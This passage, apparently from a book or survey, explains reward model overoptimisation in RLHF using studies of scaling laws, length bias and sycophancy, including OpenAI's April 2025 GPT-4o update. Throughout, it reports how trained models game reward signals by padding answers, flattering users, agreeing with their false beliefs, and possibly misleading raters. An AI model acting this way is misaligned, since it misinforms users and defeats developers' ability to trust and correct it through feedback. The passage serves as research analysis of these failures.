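Human judges make such experiments expensive. Distinguishing a 47% win rate from an even split takes about 2,200 comparisons at conventional error rates, and a full curve needs many such measurements for every reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by using a large reward model instead of human judges.

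This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and always chose the one it scored higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton generated 100,000 of these comparisons and kept 10% for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which learned only from the gold model's choices, not its scores. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model.

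They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and measured gains in standard deviations. They plotted these gains against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors undo the improvement.

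Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d^*=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The gain falls to zero at $2d^*$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and its height is $\beta d^*$. The gain falls to zero at $e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

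Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.15$ for best-of-$n$, and $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which the table gives in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn, $n$ | Gold gain, best-of-$n$ | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
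| 1.8 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 4.0 | 147 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10.0 | 60,000 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 16.0 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 54.6 | not feasible | – | 0.74 |
| 403 | not feasible | – | 0.00 |

In this example, true quality under best-of-$n$ peaks at 147 answers. The formula always gives three quarters of the maximum gain at half the peak distance, which here takes only about six answers. Reinforcement learning achieves 85% of its maximum gain at half its peak distance. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping early.

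As in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, reinforcement learning in the example needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the original policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced. Some changes to a policy also increase its divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. The same KL divergence can therefore be safe with one method and excessive with another. The two methods looked more alike when Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

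### How well the formulas predict

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the formulas by fitting different curves to their data, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. But they made one real prediction, using the formula for best-of-$n$. They chose that formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, then ran an experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The gold scores followed the predicted curve.

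The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose its shape. The formula also cannot be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. A version without this fault predicted the later scores substantially worse. With either method, the researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the one a developer can observe.

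The curves are also averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold score can rise and fall several times as $n$ grows, so the best $n$ for the whole set may be a poor choice for a particular prompt.

### What changed the size of the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in true quality. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, both constants for best-of-$n$ changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, a modest improvement in the proxy can have a large effect on the peak. In the example above, reducing $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the peak gain by 26% and nearly doubles the divergence at which it occurs.

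More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not pass this threshold much sooner than small ones, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton noted that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. Training on the same data four times didn't change the gold score, whereas using four times as much data improved it substantially.

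Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a policy with 6B parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2B. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence against the conjecture that a more capable agent will do more to defeat its evaluation, but it comes from only two sizes of model, both much weaker than current ones.

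More surprisingly, when they ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of different strengths, they found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty stopped the policy from moving further, but a run without one had the same gold score at the same distance, so the penalty worked like early stopping. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at each distance with no measurable improvement in the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading.

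This is compatible with the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues in which training without a penalty nearly halved the true reward and training with one raised it slightly. They compared policies after training, when the run without a penalty had gone far past its peak. If Gao, Schulman and Hilton are right, stopping that run earlier might have worked as well as adding a penalty. But they warned that their result could depend heavily on the training settings.

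They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model at the start of each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

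In the example, splitting the distance to the peak into four stages would raise the gain from 0.74 to 1.76. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and the calculation must fail for large $k$, because otherwise a developer could get any gain she liked by using enough stages.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality still rises and then falls under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods called IPO and SLiC. For each model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the term that keeps the policy near its starting point. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged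 the model's summaries better than those in the dataset.

With all three methods, allowing more divergence raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it. Models with a loose limit on divergence often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and got worse as they trained on the rest. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

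This effect of size seems to conflict with the earlier result that larger and smaller policies exploit a reward model equally. The explanation may be that in DPO the policy is also the reward model, with an implied score for each answer proportional to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models did resist overoptimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability. One rater preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody rated C. The best fit to these comparisons requires only that A and B remain equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% each fits perfectly, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, although nothing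 in the data suggests that C is any good. When the researchers trained a small network on a single comparison in a simple artificial problem, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rates but don't show which formula describes it.

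GPT-4 also differs from a gold reward model in that people, not GPT-4, provided the comparisons that the models learned from. Some of the measured decline could therefore reflect differences between what GPT-4 rates highly and what the original raters preferred.

### How much optimisation the data can support

A developer with more comparisons should be able to optimise harder before quality falls, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$.

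They derive it from a simple model. There is a large collection of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given answer is suitable for a particular prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so on average it picks an average answer. A policy that has learned from the comparisons can then gain at most

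$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This formula contains two separate limits. The limit from $K$ arises because excellent answers are rare under the starting policy. To raise its average reward, the policy has to make them more common, which increases its divergence from the starting policy. For every positive number $t$, a standard inequality limits the gain to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For example, a divergence of 4 nats allows a gain of at most about 2.8 standard deviations.

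$M$ sets a limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so with $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

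Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can achieve at least about 71% of the upper bound when $M$ and $K$ are large. She compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, ranks them all, and chooses the best one that suits the prompt. The same result holds for noisy comparisons if there are enough of them, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

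But the bound does not explain why quality falls. The bound never decreases as $K$ grows, so in this model a budget larger than the data can support is wasteful but harmless. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct for their proof estimates each answer's true reward correctly on average, and optimising such a proxy cannot lower the expected true reward. They advise developers to increase $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$ and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation. Their theorem does not justify that warning, though the experiments with gold reward models do.

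### Testing the formula for data

Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold reward model from the Llama family and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. The gold model and proxies therefore had less in common than the GPT-3 models in the earlier study. The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$ up to 8,192.

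For the 0.6B proxy, a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The results therefore rule out gains that grow in proportion to the amount of data, or even to its square root.

The results do not clearly favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$, which explained 99.0% of the variation. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. Statistical tests could not separate the two formulas for this proxy, though they did favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The formulas are hard to separate because their curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ stays within about 4% of its range from a straight line in $\log M$. The choice matters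 more for predicting the benefit of far larger datasets. If $\log M$ is right, each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount, while under $\sqrt{\log M}$ each adds slightly less than the last.

The abstract reports fits of 97% to 99%, but this range covers only noiseless labels. In the noisy experiments, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true ranking, and the fits ranged from 94.7% to 96.3%. Real raters disagree with each other, so the noisy experiments are closer to ordinary RLHF.

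Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of $M$ more thoroughly than the joint effect of $M$ and $K$, because they chose the best $n$ for each proxy using the gold score. They also increased $M$ by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same few prompts might see less benefit.

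The theory also assumes that a comparison helps only with the answers it includes. In the experiment, the proxies improved the choice among new answers to new prompts, so they must have generalised. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of generalisation, but they don't estimate it. The good fit is therefore evidence for slowly diminishing returns to data, but only weak evidence that the model gives the right reason for them. They did check that the fit holds even though the gold scores for individual prompts were not normally distributed, which is another departure from the theory.

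They also replaced best-of-$n$ with a calculation that reweights sampled answers the way ideal training with a KL penalty would, and got similar fits. They left actual policy training and human preferences to future work.

### The gold standard is also a model

An obvious objection to these experiments is that a gold reward model is not the principal. Developers want answers that serve their intent, and a high score from a 6B or 70B network doesn't guarantee that. The difference can be large, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton show with the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n=10$, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With $n=30{,}000$, it was an answer that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability through which water damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this at 0.55, so the additional optimisation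 raised the gold score even though the first answer was already correct.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton accept the objection and call this the main limitation of their work. In their experiment the gold model's choices are correct by definition, so the experiment measures only how well the reward model predicts its raters' choices, not how well those choices reflect the principal's intent. The same is true of Aouad and colleagues' study. Such a study cannot detect a policy that learns to mislead its raters, because the gold score would rise along with the proxy.

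The measured curves therefore probably overstate a developer's true reward, at least where optimisation favours answers that raters overrate. Real quality could start to fall while the gold score is still rising. The results may also not carry over exactly because, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton note, reward models tend to make correlated errors. A proxy may then agree with a gold model on answers that people would judge differently.

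The experiments remain relevant to ordinary RLHF. They show that a reward model trained on a judge's perfectly consistent choices still becomes misleading under enough optimisation. Human raters are less consistent, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear when they provide the comparisons.

### Tests against people and known answers

Researchers still rarely use human judges to trace the whole curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores throughout training, and uses GPT-4o to imitate people in its more realistic experiment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses a gold reward model to judge its policies.

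In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) involved people more cheaply by using summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. In most of their tests, one rater's scores served as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as true quality. In another, GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores for summaries. Without generating new text, they calculated how the average human rating would change if items with high proxy scores became more common.

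They prove that for a small divergence $K$, the gain in human rating is approximately

$$A\sqrt{K}+BK$$

Since $d=\sqrt K$, this has the same shape as the best-of-$n$ formula, with $A$ in place of $\alpha$ and $B$ in place of $-\beta$. Here the shape follows from a general expansion rather than a search for a good fit. $A$ is $\sqrt2$ times the correlation between the proxy and human quality, multiplied by the standard deviation of human quality. $B$ depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are, so two proxies with the same correlation with human ratings can have different curves. A negative $B$ means that the gains are already slowing.

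Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the other 70%. Using both made the predictions more accurate than using $A$ alone. A developer could use this method to estimate the benefit of mild optimisation before optimising.

However, Choi and colleagues checked divergences only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2, the mildest form of best-of-$n$, has a divergence of 0.19. Their human ratings therefore support the start of the curve but do not test whether quality later falls, and they say that a negative $B$ does not predict a collapse. They also trained a model with DPO and obtained about half the gain they calculated for the same divergence, although a reward model, not people, scored that experiment.

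Questions with known answers can measure true quality without human raters or gold models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment that used them to test legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%, a difference of only 14 questions. A larger test gave a much clearer result. Of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had got right, and got only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

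## Why do trained assistants flatter and pad their answers?

As in the legal experiment, a model's answers can become longer and more polished without becoming more accurate. A rater can quickly see length, neat formatting and a friendly tone, but checking a legal argument takes time and knowledge. If raters favour these features even slightly, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for the features themselves, and training will then produce more of them.

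Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits that survive when training compresses many human preferences into a single score, such as long answers, exaggerated politeness, heavy formatting and sycophancy. They argue that a policy can add these features more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so optimisation makes them more common.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human raters' choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), preferences inferred from upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and pairs of replies that a model wrote under different instructions, such as to be helpful or unhelpful (RLCD).

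They grouped answers whose lengths differed by at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), then compared scores before and after PPO within each group. Length explains little of the improvement within a group, so they attributed the rest of the overall gain to longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
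| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 98% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to answers from after it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, length still explained 85% of a much smaller gain.

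For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers, but that bias cannot fully explain the result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the policies trained on length.

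Training towards a target length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy reached the target by adding description. Some of the extra length may have been useful. The clearer problem is with the reward models, which were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons but guided training no better than a token count.

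The preference data only mildly favoured longer answers, which won 56% of the pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small number of easy examples. The reward models gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, and most of the models' errors on these pairs were cases where the shorter answer had won.

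Removing pairs until neither longer nor shorter answers had an advantage worked well on Stack. The correlation with length almost disappeared, the trained policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model became barely more accurate than chance, which suggests it had learned little besides length.

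These models were small by current standards, but the problem persists. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) still describe standard reward models as prone to overrating length and sycophantic phrasing, and propose a design meant to ignore both in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. The 86-word growth in the legal experiment is a recent measurement of the same tendency in a policy, though it does not show how much of the reward came from length.

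### Agreement in raters' choices

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) notes that the everyday word implies calculated insincerity for personal gain, but a model can acquire the behaviour without that motive.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now several generations old. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake it had not made. Even when the user only hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy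 fell by up to 27%. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To see whether raters had encouraged flattery, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and then used these labels to predict which answer the rater chose. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, though truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the raters' bias towards agreement was mild.

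The researchers then examined the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2, which was trained partly on these comparisons. They wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and used the model to score replies that either agreed with the user or corrected the error. Persuasive replies that agreed with the user outscored bare corrections 95% of the time. They usually scored lower than corrections that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time.

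The 95% figure probably overstates how much the reward model favors agreement, because the model may have scored the bare corrections lower for their lack of detail. The agreeing replies were also unusually strong, since Sharma and colleagues had chosen each from 4,096 samples using a similar reward model. The 45% figure is more troubling because both replies in that comparison offered an explanation. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions, so some presumably found the false explanation convincing.

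Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on the policy's sycophancy. Best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds that Sharma and colleagues measured. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 increased some kinds, including biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

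Other evidence also suggests that the reward model was too tolerant of sycophancy. When the researchers added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation the reward model scored, best-of-$n$ consistently selected less sycophantic replies. They also sampled 4,096 replies per prompt from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always favoured the truth.

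### How training amplifies a small preference

Mixed results like these raise the question of when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer it with a quantity they call reward tilt. Take a prompt $x$ in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct him. The tilt is the difference between the two groups' average scores, with each reply weighted by its probability under the reference policy:

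$$\Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\mid y\text{ agrees}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\mid y\text{ corrects}\big]$$

Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering reply 20% of the time and a correction otherwise, and the flattering reply scores one point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose it 73% of the time. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery, which start at 0.25, by $e^{1/\beta}$.

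| KL penalty strength, $\beta$ | Probability of the flattering reply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

With a weak penalty, the policy flatters more often than raters preferred flattery. If raters chose the flattering reply only 56% of the time, training with $\beta=0.1$ would still raise the policy's probability of giving it from 20% to 74%.

In general, let $p$ be the starting probability of agreement, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting replies. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the probability of agreement by

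$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

When $\beta$ is large, this is approximately $p(1-p)\Delta/\beta$, so the sign of the tilt determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. Their conclusion that a policy confident of the truth, with $p$ near zero, is almost immune holds for mild optimisation but not for strong optimisation. With a one-point advantage and $\beta=0.25$, the probability of a flattering reply rises from 1% to 36%.

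Under strong optimisation, a few high-scoring replies can affect the policy more than average scores do. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of flattering replies score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Corrections then average 1 and flattering replies average 0.25. If 20% of replies are flattering before training, that share falls to 19% under weak optimisation ($\beta=10$) but rises to 43% under strong optimisation ($\beta=1$), because the policy shifts towards the few flattering replies that score 5. A developer who checked only average scores would expect training to reduce flattery in both cases.

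Best-of-$n$ carries the same risk, and there even a tiny lead in score is enough for a flattering reply to win.

Shapira and colleagues also relate the tilt to raters' preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is enough data, the tilt equals the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction, averaged over all such pairs. The percentage of comparisons that agreeing replies win can therefore be misleading. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies win 54% of all comparisons, yet the tilt is −0.09, because the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins in the average.

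### How often agreement scores higher

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt in real reward models using factual questions with added pressure from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, they sampled 64 replies from a model told to support the user's view and 64 from the same model told to put accuracy first.

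Three public reward models, of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were not noticeably better. On the remaining prompts, the correcting replies scored higher on average, which helps to explain why optimisation sometimes makes a model less sycophantic.

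The 30–40% is only a rough estimate of how often these reward models favour agreement itself. The two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in style as well as opinion, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. If the agreeing answers were longer or more enthusiastic, a reward model could have scored them higher for that reason alone. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as one in which the user guesses that the assistant's favourite colour is blue. Developers of commercial assistants often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

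The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of their tilt and ran best-of-$n$ on replies from a different model, which was not told to agree with the user or correct them. As $n$ grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt. Some relationship was likely, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the replies, but it is useful to know that scores for deliberately one-sided replies predicted what would happen with ordinary ones. A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but Shapira and colleagues report that comparison for all prompts together, so it does not test whether the tilt predicts the direction of change.

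They propose to correct the reward by subtracting a penalty from every reply that agrees with a false belief. For a given prompt, the penalty is

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with a one-point advantage, this equals 1 at any $\beta$, and subtracting it returns flattery to 20%. Of all policies that agree with the user no more often than the reference policy, the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty is the same for all agreeing replies, so training can still favour clearer or more polite replies, both among those that agree and among those that don't. The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove any already present in the reference policy.

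Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all of them. Training would still need a way to recognise false beliefs and detect agreement with them. A policy could learn to agree in ways the detector missed, for example by accepting a false premise without stating it. The researchers did not train a model with their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$. They consider it an open question whether a developer can reduce sycophancy while keeping the other benefits of RLHF.

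They also conjecture that the tilt will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because a user who holds a misconception may prefer a reply that agrees with it. An independent rater is less likely to share the misconception. They have not tested this, but an incident in 2025 showed what can happen when a developer gives more weight to user ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

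On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

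A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above a flattering reply, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 1.5 points ahead. If the main signal gets 70% of the weight and users' ratings get 30%, the correction leads by 0.25 points. With equal weights, flattery leads by 0.25. If 20% of replies are flattering before training and $\beta$ is 0.25, training reduces that share to 8% with the 70/30 weights and raises it to 40% with equal weights. These invented numbers show how a useful signal can become harmful when it takes weight from another one.

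Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the positive test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

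The A/B tests could not independently check the new reward because they relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn users' approval would likely do well on such measures, whether it helped users or merely pleased them. The testers' impressions were less precise but did not depend on users' approval.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

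In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that behaviour problems could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that sycophancy tests would become part of the release process. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

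The incident is strong evidence that a commercial developer can release a much more sycophantic model without noticing. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the new signal from the effects of the other changes.

### Sycophancy in 2026 and what users want

Sycophancy remains common in models that anyone can download. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families, at stages from pretraining to release. The pretrained models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the user named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

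Confidence in an answer therefore protects less against sycophancy than Shapira and colleagues' formula might suggest. The formula depends on how likely the model is to agree after the user objects, which can be high even if the model was sure of its answer beforehand. Yao and colleagues' results also do not show that reward models are solely responsible, because the later training includes supervised fine-tuning. They distinguish two kinds of sycophancy with different origins, and earlier researchers had found some sycophancy in pretrained models. Yao and colleagues' figures are for open models, and the closed models behind the most popular assistants may be more or less sycophantic.

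Some users may want some of this behaviour. A longer answer can be more informative, and an encouraging one can help a nervous beginner keep going. Changing an answer after an objection is sometimes right, because the user may have information that the model lacks. Users in OpenAI's A/B tests apparently liked the update, and OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Batzner and colleagues point out that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it, although the concept depends on human perception. They also find that researchers measure it in five different ways and struggle to distinguish it from related behaviour.

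The objection is persuasive for tone and length, where people's preferences differ and a developer could let each user choose. It is much weaker for factual errors. Someone who asks whether muscle turns into fat probably wants to know the answer, even if he would enjoy hearing that his guess was right. But he may press thumbs-up on a reply that confirms a wrong guess, because he cannot tell that it is wrong. His rating then reflects how much he liked the reply, and a developer who trains on it learns little about which reply he would have chosen if he had known the facts.

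## What happens when human raters cannot judge the work?

A user or paid rater who cannot tell that an answer is wrong may reward it. When a rater does this, the rating no longer reflects what the developer wants. Even a reward model that predicted every rater perfectly would reproduce the mistake, and training would favour answers that look right over correct ones.

### Effort spent on the signal

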